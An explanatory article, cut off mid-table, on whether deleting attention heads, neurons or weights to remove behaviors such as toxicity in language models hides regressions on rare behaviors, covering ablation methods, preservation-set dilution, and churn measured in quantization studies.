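# Do Surgical Component Removals in Language Models Hide Regressions on Rare Behaviors?

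## What is a component removal, and what would a hidden regression be?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Nobody assigns jobs to parts of the network during training, but some parts turn out to matter much more for one behavior than for others. This suggests a simple repair. If a few parts are mostly responsible for an unwanted behavior, an engineer can delete them and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

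Removing components began as a way to study models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces it to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 attention heads of the model BERT by removing them and found that most contributed little to performance. Others then tried using deletion to correct a model's behavior. In *Circuit Breaking*, for example, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) made the small model GPT-2 produce less toxic text by cutting 12 of its 11,611 internal connections. A targeted removal is a small deletion like this one, meant to stop a single behavior, called the target behavior. It is still unclear what else disappears with it. Suppose a company finds a few dozen attention heads that promote insults and slurs in its assistant's replies, and deletes them. Understanding what could go wrong requires knowing what a head does.

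### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it only by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum as the residual stream, a channel through which all the layers communicate. At the end of the stack, for each token:

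final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes how much weight to give the current token and each earlier one, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number from the stream, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) accordingly treats both heads and neurons as units that each add one term to a shared sum.

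After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation of the logits is linear, so each head directly raises or lowers each token's logit. In a made-up example, an insult has a logit of 5 and a neutral word has a logit of 4, so the insult is about 2.7 times as likely. If one head supplied 2 of the insult's 5 points, deleting that head would make the neutral word about 2.7 times as likely as the insult.

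Because the heads' terms are added together in a sum, one can set a head's term to zero without changing the term of any other head in its layer, as Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* Their five models have between 128 and 1,152 heads each. Models have far more neurons than heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted 229,376 to 350,208 neurons in models with roughly two to four billion weights. Removing a term also changes what later layers compute, because they take the stream as their input. The direct effect on the logits can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but finding the indirect effect requires running the altered model, and that effect can differ from one text to the next.

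### Ways of taking a component out

Ablating a component means replacing its output with some other value. Li and Janson (2024) describe the common choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another text, drawn at random. In all three cases, the new value carries no information about the text the model is processing.

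A head's output consists of an average plus a variation that depends on the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. Zero is therefore not a neutral replacement. If a head adds nearly the same vector to every text, mean ablation changes almost nothing, but zero ablation removes a vector that was part of every later layer's input throughout training.

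Li and Janson separate two kinds of harm from replacing a component's output. In deletion, the model loses information it needed. In what they call spoofing, the replacement value misleads later components, either because it resembles the output for some different text or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the stream. To tell the two apart, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage and tested it on GPT-2 with sentences in which the model must supply the correct one of two names. For the median component, the damage under this constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. On this task at least, most of the damage from zero ablation comes from the misleading value.

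That matters for the company with the toxic heads because zeroing a head can disturb a behavior even if the head contributed no specific information to it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the same explanation for why the experimenters had to keep more components to preserve performance on a task when they used zero ablation.

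### Pruning, fine-tuning and the removal of directions

Researchers usually ablate a component while the model runs, leaving its stored weights unchanged. Pruning permanently sets stored weights to zero, most often to make the model smaller or faster, but sometimes to remove a behavior. Setting all of a head's output weights to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating that head at every position. Pruning can also remove a single weight. Ablation is the neater way to cut one connection, so that head B no longer receives head A's output while every other component still does.

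Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues training on new examples, changes many weights slightly, and can create new behavior. Li, Davies and Nadeau prefer ablation for two reasons. First, an edit that can only switch off a few connections has little room to memorize a small set of bad examples. Second, cutting connections only reduces the information available to the model, so it should leave the rest of the model working normally. Li's later work with Janson weakens the second argument, because the value substituted for a cut connection can add misleading information. A removal that changes only a few parts of a model can still affect many behaviors.

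The removal of a direction is a relative of component removal and easy to confuse with it. Models appear to represent some concepts as directions in the space of activations, the vectors that pass through the network, although Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings. If v is a direction of length one and h is the residual stream, one removes the direction by computing

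h ← h − (h · v) v

which leaves h with no extent along v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this at all 80 layers of a model, since later layers could otherwise write the direction back in.

This procedure leaves every head and neuron running and removes only what each would have passed on along v. Deleting a head removes everything that head adds, along every direction, but other components can still supply the unwanted concept. Side effects of direction removal are therefore only indirect evidence about component removal. In a control from the same experiment, removing a random direction left the studied behavior in place but changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another. Altered text is a normal result of almost any edit and does not by itself show damage.

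### Why the second goal is harder to test

A targeted removal has to stop the target behavior and leave other behaviors intact. Li, Davies and Nadeau call the first goal efficacy and the second specificity. They define a behavior as a distribution of inputs and correct outputs on which the model has low loss, meaning that it predicts well. A removal meets the efficacy goal if loss on the target behavior ends up above some threshold, and the specificity goal if loss is no higher than before on *every* behavior completely disjoint from the target.

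A few hundred prompts that used to draw out toxic replies can largely test the first condition, because it concerns only one distribution. The second condition concerns every other distribution, which no finite set of tests can cover, so researchers choose some control behaviors and measure those. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score of this kind, which divides the size of the removal's effect on the target by the summed sizes of its effects on the target and the controls. If a removal shifts the target by 0.4 and two controls by 0.05 each, the score is 0.8. Adding a third control that the same removal shifts by 0.5 lowers the score to 0.4, although the model has not changed.

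The word "disjoint" leaves a second gap in the definition. A moderator's report that quotes an abusive message contains toxic text. If the target distribution includes such text, the report overlaps with the target and the definition does not cover it, even though most people who ask for a less abusive assistant still want such reports.

Whether a removal can meet the second goal depends on how specialized components are, and the evidence on this conflicts. Li and Subramani identified the heads and whole MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks, then zeroed each task's set and measured accuracy on all six. Removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did, or 5.4 points under a second selection method. With sets of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Zeroing these heads and whole MLP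 layers removes much more of the model than zeroing a few dozen heads, and the MLP layers probably account for much of the overlap between tasks. In one model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers. The other three were heads that seemed to have general-purpose roles.

Kadir and colleagues looked for narrower heads. In each of their models, they found one to nine that passed tests for being both important to copying a domain name or an IP address from the prompt and selective for that task. Deleting such a head harmed copying more than it harmed three control tasks on average (naming the category of the record, explaining what "IP" stands for, and doing arithmetic). This is evidence that fairly specialized heads exist, though it is limited to three controls.

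### What a hidden regression is

In software, a regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. If removing a component makes a language model worse at something it did correctly before, and the reported scores don't show this, the loss is a hidden regression. Side effects that are harmless or improve a behavior are not regressions. "Hidden" means that no published result shows the loss, and it doesn't imply that anyone concealed it.

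Experiments on toxic heads are examples of what studies usually report. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) zeroed the heads most associated with toxic words. This made a model with 8 billion weights less toxic, but in a model with 70 billion weights it worked no better than zeroing random heads. The two measures were a toxicity classifier and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly shifted the output of selected heads instead of deleting them, and its main results cover toxicity, perplexity and fluency.

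In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) reversed the sign of 32 heads in Mistral-7B, a stronger intervention than deletion. Toxic completions fell by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. In a companion experiment, they reversed heads that promote country names and scored trivia questions with country answers separately from the rest. Answers that named a country got worse, as intended, and the other answers also got worse, but more slowly. Scoring the two groups separately made it possible to compare these losses.

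Now return to the company that deleted its toxic heads. Toxicity is down and perplexity is flat. Depending on what else those heads did, its users might have lost the assistant's ability to

- quote an abusive message exactly in a moderation report, without softening it
- translate a threatening letter for a court with the threat intact
- explain to a teacher what a slur means and why it offends
- notice that a politely worded message is an insult
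- write convincing lines for a cruel character in a play
- discuss a word that a community has reclaimed for itself without treating it as abuse.

These are possibilities, not findings. The last is close to a concern of Wang and colleagues, who warn that people could misuse detoxification to suppress legitimate content and censor marginalized voices. All six would be easy to overlook. For example, a softened quotation is fluent and contains no insult, so it would score well on both a toxicity classifier and a fluency rating. The moderator who receives it may never see it next to the original message.

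### Three meanings of "rare"

Such losses are most likely to stay hidden when the behavior is rare. Here, a behavior is rare if the inputs on which the model does it correctly make up a very small share of the test data or of actual use. Writers use "rare" for at least three situations.

Sometimes the input is rare. A request to summarize a complaint is ordinary, but few people write that request in Faroese, and training data contains little Faroese. These inputs are easy to recognize, and a tester who thinks of the language can collect examples.

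Sometimes only the answer is rare. "Who designed this bridge?" is a common kind of question in a common language, even when the engineer's name is obscure. The wording doesn't show that the question is unusual, so a tester needs to know how often the fact appears in the training data or a proxy for it.

A behavior can also be rare because the situation that calls for it seldom occurs. For example, a model may need to decline a particular kind of dangerous request that almost nobody makes. The request can be in plain English, and the reply can be the same polite refusal the model gives every day, but ordinary usage logs may contain no example of such a request.

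The three can overlap, as when someone makes the dangerous request in Faroese, but a model that keeps its Faroese after a removal may still have lost the unusual refusal or the facts about the obscure engineer. A head that contributes little to an average score, like most of those in BERT, may contribute little everywhere, or a great deal on a few inputs that barely affect the average. Barez and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that components outside the main mechanism for a behavior may still handle its edge cases. The remaining components can also partly make up for a missing one, an effect known as self-repair, so a small drop in the score doesn't show whether the head did nothing or other components took over its work.

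## How are components chosen, and what can the choice overlook?

An engineer who wants to delete a behavior first has to find the components responsible for it. A model has too many heads, neurons and weights to inspect one at a time, so researchers score every candidate and delete those that rank highest. The score usually weighs a component's importance on examples of the target behavior against its importance on a sample of other text, called the preservation set. A behavior with no examples in the preservation set has little protection, except where it shares components with behaviors that do appear there.

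### Learning which connections to cut

The 12 connections that Li and colleagues cut in GPT-2 came out of a training process. They drew the model as a graph with 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Apart from heads in the same layer, which do not communicate, each node connects to every later one, which makes 11,611 connections. Each connection gets its own dial, w, between 0 and 1. If head A would normally send the vector v to head B, then B receives

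w · v + (1 − w) · μ

where μ is the replacement value, either zero or A's average output. Every dial starts at 1, so the model at first behaves normally. Training adjusts the dials, leaves the model's own weights alone, and tries to make this total as small as possible:

loss on ordinary text − α · loss on toxic text + λ · amount of cutting

The minus sign favors cuts that make the model predict toxic text badly. The constant α weights this goal against keeping loss low on ordinary text. It was 0.2 for the 12 cuts, so an increase of 1 in loss on toxic text could offset an increase of up to 0.2 in loss on ordinary text. The penalty λ grows during training, so the search first finds a set of cuts that works and then drops the unnecessary ones. At the end, each dial below a threshold is set to 0 and the rest are set to 1.

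Li and colleagues took 10,000 samples of ordinary text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The toxic text came from posts on 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that an automatic classifier rated above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues compared the cuts with two kinds of fine-tuning. In joint fine-tuning, they sought the same trade-off between ordinary and toxic text by changing the model's weights. In task arithmetic, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

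| Model | Toxicity of completions, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut (zero ablation) | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut (mean ablation) | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The worst prompts are those that the original model completed with a toxicity above 0.9. The 12 cuts increased perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, by about 1.6% on ordinary text.

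The last column shows an extra test. Li and colleagues put toxic text before ordinary text and measured how well the model predicted the ordinary part, because they thought an edit against toxicity was especially likely to destroy this ability. The jointly fine-tuned model had almost stopped producing toxic completions and predicted ordinary text slightly better than the original model, but its perplexity on ordinary text after toxic text was about 16 times as high. For the model with 12 cuts, this perplexity barely changed.

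A single overall average could easily have hidden this. If a tester had mixed both kinds of text into one test set, the fine-tuned model would have had a better average than the original as long as fewer than about 1 text in 117 followed something toxic, because an improvement of 0.024 on each of the other texts would have outweighed a worsening of 2.785 on that one.

The cuts did well here, but they were a mild edit, which has less opportunity to cause damage. Toxicity on the worst prompts stayed at 0.567, against 0.008 after joint fine-tuning. The model could still predict toxic text almost as well as before. Loss on the toxic posts that the original model had predicted fairly well rose only from 4.435 to 4.486. By the efficacy standard of Li and colleagues, most of the behavior remained. Their extra test also covers only one side effect, which they had thought of in advance.

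In a smaller experiment, they trained a mask on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 connections lowered accuracy on one chosen digit from nearly perfect to 21%, about the level of guessing, while average accuracy on the other nine fell from 99% to 97%. The average doesn't show whether that loss was spread across the nine digits or all came from one digit, whose accuracy would then have dropped by about 18 points.

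### Comparing how strongly neurons fire

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a cheaper score that needs no training. They ran the model on a "forget" set, with examples of the target behavior, and a "retain" set, which served as the preservation set. On each, they recorded the neurons' activations, the numbers that the neurons compute. Most neurons stay near zero on most inputs, so Pochinkov and Schoots took the average size of a neuron's activation, ignoring its sign, as the neuron's importance to a dataset. Then

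score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the top 2% of neurons, recomputed all the scores on the altered model, and repeated this up to 50 times. One reason for recomputing is self-repair: a neuron that looked unimportant may matter more after a deletion.

The main target was the ability to write code, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with its GitHub material excluded. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a removal that reduced accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. A lighter removal reduced accuracy on code by about 35% and on general text by 5%. Both removals are much larger than a few dozen heads. Deleting entire heads gave poorer results than deleting single neurons. Closely related abilities were also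 harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping programming in general worked less well than removing programming while keeping general text.

A neuron can activate strongly without mattering to the output. The ratio also gives high scores to neurons whose uses outside the target behavior are rare, not just to neurons devoted to the target. For example, two hypothetical neurons both have an average activation of 0.5 on the forget set. Neuron A also averages 0.5 on the retain set, so its score is 1. Neuron B has zero activation on the retain set except at one token in 10,000, where its activation is 5. Its retain-set average is therefore 0.0005, and its score is 1,000. B ranks far ahead of A for deletion, even if it is essential to a rare behavior at that one token.

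The choice of average changes how severe this problem is. Pochinkov and Schoots also tried the root mean square, which squares the activations, averages them and takes the square root. Squaring gives more weight to occasional strong activations, so a use with frequency f is scaled by √f instead of f. By this measure, B's importance to the retain set is 0.05, and its score is 10 if it fires steadily on the forget set. Pochinkov and Schoots found that the choice of measure sometimes made little difference and sometimes a substantial one, and they chose the average size because it performed well most reliably. They judged performance by accuracy on code and general text, which would not change much if the model lost something it needs once in 10,000 tokens.

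### Scoring weights by their gradients

A third approach estimates what would happen to the loss if a weight were gone. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used it to find the individual weights that support harmful answers. For a weight W and a loss L, the score is

I(W) = E[W · dL/dW]

where E stands for the average over examples. The derivative dL/dW is the slope of the loss as W changes. Setting W to zero moves it by −W, so the loss changes by approximately −W · dL/dW. A score of −0.02 on harmful answers therefore means that deleting the weight would raise the loss on them by about 0.02 and make them less likely. A single pass forward and backward through the network yields the scores of all the weights, however many billions there are.

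Orgad and colleagues computed the scores on two datasets. On 412 harmful requests with harmful answers, they kept the sign, because they wanted to delete only weights that promote such answers. On 412 ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, they used absolute values, so as to protect any weight with a large influence in either direction. They then pruned

(top fraction q on harmful answers) minus (top fraction p on ordinary instructions)

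The method keeps a weight that is important for harmful answers if it also ranks high on the preservation set. Pruning 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to reduce harmful answers sharply.

Every step involves a decision about what to protect. An earlier team had filtered safety-related prompts out of the Alpaca data. This keeps the method from accidentally protecting harmful material, but it probably also leaves few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues chose the values of p and q that gave the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, among settings that brought harmfulness below 0.1. If no setting did, they accepted a drop in TriviaQA accuracy of up to a tenth. TriviaQA was therefore their only measure of the model's other abilities when they chose the cutoffs, although they later tested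 the pruned models on a much broader set of benchmarks.

The score can also respond to features that the target examples share but that don't make them harmful. Orgad and colleagues got better results from plain text than from text with the special markers that separate turns in a chat. They suspect that when the markers are present, the score picks out weights that process them.

The slope of the loss can also understate a weight's importance. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 7 logits, which gives it a probability of 99.9%, and one weight adds 8 logits to that lead. Without the weight, the wrong answer would lead by 1 logit and the loss would rise by about 1.3. But when the model is this confident, a small change in any weight barely affects the loss, so the slope is close to zero and the estimated rise is only 0.007, too low by a factor of about 180. A weight can therefore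 be essential to something the model does with near certainty and still rank low, even if the preservation set contains an example of it.

### How averaging dilutes rare needs

All these methods average over a preservation set, and the cost to rare behaviors follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that only one behavior uses a weight, that this behavior makes up a share f of the text, and that deleting the weight raises the loss on the behavior by s. The weight does nothing anywhere else. Its importance, averaged over all text, is

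f · s + (1 − f) · 0 = f · s

If the behavior occurs once in 10,000 examples and s is 2, which makes the right answer about seven times less likely, the weight's importance is 0.0002. Suppose deleting another weight raises the loss by 0.001 on every example, which no user would notice. That weight's importance is five times as high. If the cutoff for protection is 0.001, the method keeps the second weight but can delete the first.

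That calculation assumes that the preservation set reflects the true frequency, and a small one seldom can. The probability that n randomly drawn examples contain no case of the behavior is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 examples, a set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no cases of it. For a set of 412, the number that Orgad and colleagues used, the chance is 96%. Even with 10,000 web texts, as in the GPT-2 experiment, it is 37%. A set needs about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

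In this example, a larger random sample makes the weight less likely to be protected. With 1,000 examples, about one draw in ten includes the behavior. A single case then counts for a thousandth of the average and gives the weight an importance of 0.002, which is above the cutoff, so the weight survives by luck. A million examples would contain around 100 cases. The importance would then be close to its true value of 0.0002, and the method would leave the weight unprotected almost every time. Orgad and colleagues report that 412 examples worked better than 128 and that still larger samples brought no meaningful improvement. This would be expected if the common abilities were already covered, but it doesn't show that the rare ones were.

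It would help to deliberately include rare behaviors far more often than they occur in real use. Another option is to score the weights separately on each kind of text and protect any weight that ranks high on at least one. Both remedies only cover behaviors that someone has thought of.

The learned mask involves the same trade-off, with importance measured as extra loss on ordinary text. If α is 0.2 and we ignore the penalty on cutting, destroying the rare behavior in this example would improve the training objective as soon as it raised the loss on toxic text by 0.001.

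A rare behavior usually shares most of its components with common ones. Summarizing a complaint in Faroese, for example, uses whatever the model uses for summaries in general, and a preservation set full of English summaries would protect that part. Small removals also affect very little of the network. If a behavior had 1,000 weights of its own in a model with 8 billion, and someone deleted 80,000 weights at random, the expected number of the behavior's own weights deleted would be 0.01. In practice, the deleted weights are chosen because they rank high on the target behavior, so a rare behavior is most exposed when it uses the same parts of the model as the target. For the company with the toxic heads, this means the removal is more likely to damage the model's ability to quote an abusive message exactly than its ability to name an obscure engineer. The difficulty that Pochinkov and Schoots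 had in separating Python from other programming is consistent with this.

### Heads whose removal improves a score

Deleting part of a model sometimes raises a benchmark score, which can make the part look useless or harmful. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for such cases in three models with about 3 billion weights each. For each model and task, they zeroed each head in turn and measured accuracy on a discovery set, usually of 2,000 examples. They kept the ten most promising heads and considered every single head, pair and triple among them, for a total of 175 candidate sets. They chose the set with the largest gain and tested it on examples not used in the search.

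Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where removing at most three of SmolLM3's 576 heads raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. Most of the other gains were between one and three percentage points. The smaller gains are less certain, since 1.6 points on a test of 500 programming problems is eight problems. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how much the chosen sets and their gains would change with different discovery examples.

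They measured each removal only on the task for which they had chosen it. They had tests of arithmetic, programming, reading comprehension and everyday inference for every model, but they do not report whether the SmolLM3 that improved at arithmetic got worse at the other three. The arithmetic gain is also a net figure of 131 more right answers on 1,000 test questions, so the model may now miss some questions that it used to get right. The search counts such losses on the discovery set, but only to choose between candidates with the same net gain.

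Their theorem explains why the missing measurements matter. It is about a very simple attention model with three heads that learns two tasks at once. The inputs U, V and W are each randomly +1 or −1.

- Task A shows the model U and V. The right answer is b · V, so U is a distraction.
- Task B shows the model U and W. The right answer is a · U + c · W, so U is useful.

The model has to multiply U by the same coefficient in both tasks. The correct coefficient is 0 for task A and a for task B. Training equally on both tasks gives a coefficient of a/2, with an average squared error of a²/4 on each task. If a is 2, the error is 1 on each.

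Nguyen and colleagues proved that training from small random weights concentrates each of the three inputs almost entirely in one head, and that each head is equally likely to be that head. Each of the other two inputs has a 2/3 chance of ending up in a different head from U, so the probability that one head handles only U is 4/9. Deleting that head sets the coefficient of U to 0. When a = 2, this lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

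Someone who tested only task A would report a perfect result. But training had already reached the lowest possible total error, so any improvement on A had to come with at least as large a loss on B. Training doesn't bring real language models to a perfect optimum, and benchmark accuracy differs from the loss that training minimizes, so some heads may simply do harm. Nguyen and colleagues offer the theorem as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gains in their three models. They also cite earlier work by Held and Yang, who improved a multilingual model's performance in a chosen language by pruning heads that interfered with it. Such heads may well serve other languages.

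### Does a neuron have one job or several?

Hidden damage would be harder to predict if single components did several unrelated things. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) argue that one head or neuron can take part in several capabilities, and that one capability can spread over many components. They therefore adjust weight matrices throughout the model instead of selecting whole components. They train a small adjustment until the model can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones on the target task. The training objective also penalizes any effect of the adjustment on general text, averaged over the samples. This method avoids removing whole components that serve several capabilities, but the average can still hide a large effect on a rare behavior.

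In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the view, long held by most interpretability researchers, that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The paper counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata roughly estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight weak activations are given. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. According to Cammarata, such extra responses mostly develop from the main job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

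Other work supports at least part of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, grouped each neuron's functions into "modes". Most neurons in the model it studied had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

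Pruning a neuron removes both of its poles, so it can remove two main jobs even if each pole has only one. By Cammarata's estimate, around 90 of the 100 poles in fifty typical neurons would have one main job, seven would have two related ones, and two to four would do something that nobody yet understands.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron can contribute the same concept in unrelated contexts. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds the name "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An engineer who deleted this neuron to weaken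 the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also remove some support for a fact about the Bible.

Both facts would probably survive, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. But the engineer would have had little warning, because the automatic description of when this neuron fires does not mention "John". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers selected neurons for safety uses by combining such descriptions with the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and a readout of what it adds to the output. The readout is needed because a description can omit what a neuron adds, as this one omits "John".

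The claim that most neurons have one dominant mode is also weakest for rare uses. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A mode can account for a small part of a neuron's total effect either because it never matters much or because it is seldom needed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) asked how far such findings depend on the prompts used, since models can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested a related finding, that a model needs only a small share of its neurons for each token. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times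 as many as the smallest, so each prediction in a large model relies on more neurons that a removal could affect.

If most neurons have one job, training has rarely put unrelated abilities in the same neuron, so deleting a neuron for insults is unlikely to damage an ability like long division. But a neuron's single job may still serve several behaviors. A neuron that detects slurs could help a model recognize, explain, and write insults, and deleting it would affect all three, however cleanly it represents slurs.

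The findings are also about MLP neurons, while the company in the running example deletes attention heads. Li and Subramani found that removing heads and whole MLP layers had far less task-specific effects than removing individual neurons, so evidence that neurons are specialized gives little reason to think that heads are.

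## How can an average score stay the same while behavior changes?

Suppose a company deletes the attention heads linked to toxic output from its model, and average benchmark accuracy stays at 71.3%. The unchanged average can hide two kinds of change. In dilution, the model loses a behavior, but too few test items involve it to move the average noticeably. In cancellation, some right answers become wrong while about as many wrong answers become right. Comparing the original and modified models' answers item by item reveals cancellation, but it reveals a diluted loss only if some test items involve the behavior.

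### Dilution

Averaging dilutes rare behaviors in test scores just as it does in preservation sets. If a behavior appears in 1 of 10,000 prompts and its success rate falls from 95% to zero, the average falls by

95 × 1/10,000 = 0.0095 percentage points

The company's average would fall from 71.3% to 71.2905%, which still rounds to 71.3%. Even a complete loss like this one lowers the average by at least a tenth of a point only if the behavior makes up at least 1 in 950 prompts.

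The average can also fall only slightly when many behaviors are lost. If the removal destroyed 100 behaviors of this kind, the average would fall by 0.95 points, and a slight decline in one common ability could cause the same drop.

### Cancellation

When both models answer the same test, some items break (they go from right to wrong) and others heal (they go from wrong to right). Then

net change in accuracy = share healed − share broken

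churn = share healed + share broken

If 60 of 1,000 items break and 58 heal, accuracy falls by 0.2 points and churn is 11.8%.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculated how much two models' correct answers can differ when their accuracy is the same. If both have accuracy α, the share of items that both get right can be anywhere between max(0, 2α − 1) and α. At 60% accuracy that is between 20% and 60%, so up to 40% of all items could go from right to wrong without changing the score. At 95% accuracy, at most 5% could, because only 5% of items were wrong to begin with and could become right to offset the losses. A large loss on a behavior the model nearly always gets right would therefore show up in a separate score for that behavior, but in a mixed test, gains on other items can still offset it.

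Removing single heads has produced some direct evidence of such offsetting. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed one head at a time in a small mathematical model and scored 500 problems by subject. Without one head, accuracy rose from 49% to 61% in geometry but fell from 66% to 59% in precalculus. Four other subjects improved slightly and one stayed the same, so the overall score went up. The 500 problems cover seven subjects, so a seven-point change in one subject is only about five problems and could be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report how many individual answers changed.

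A better score doesn't mean that a model is closer to the original. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing eight attention layers from a model with 4 billion weights lowered its accuracy at classifying movie reviews by 13 points, while removing 16 lowered it by less than 4.

### Flips in compressed models

Most item-by-item data come from studies of quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. These data show how much change an average can hide, but the company can't use them to estimate how much churn deleting heads would cause, because quantization changes nearly all of a model's weights slightly, while a targeted removal deletes a few parts completely.

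Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips to measure how compression changes a model. They compared original and compressed versions of chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and counted the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their flip rate is the churn defined above. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have increased the flip totals on multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

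In the main comparison, of six quantization methods on seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2 points while churn reached 13.6%. Only one method, which kept 8 bits per weight, caused almost no churn. Churn was higher in some other experiments, ranging from 12% to 30% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems.

Dutta and colleagues also tested two methods closer to component removal on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. As they dropped more of the last layers, churn increased almost linearly while accuracy changed little. Pruning more individual weights had a similar effect. These results show the effects of deletion directly, but only for whole layers and large fractions of the weights.

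*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion weights on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and an 8-bit copy scored 49.5%, yet the two gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. This figure includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so it isn't comparable with churn.

Perplexity, the other measure that studies of toxic heads usually report, can hide changes in the same way because it depends on the average log-probability of the tokens in a text. If an edit raises one token's log-probability by 1 and lowers another's by 1, perplexity stays the same, although the edit has multiplied the first token's probability by about 2.7 and divided the second's by about 2.7. Dutta and colleagues found that the changes from quantization looked like symmetric noise of this kind on Wikipedia text.

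### Singh's survey of public test results

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured cancellation in test results published by others. The survey covers 1,707 comparisons, each between an original model and a quantized version on the same prompts from one task. Of these, 1,398 come from an archive of models compressed by volunteers, mostly from 2023. The other 309 come from one company's compressed versions of Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion weights.

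| | Older models | Newer models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 | 1,707 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Median net change, in points | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Churn divided by net change | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

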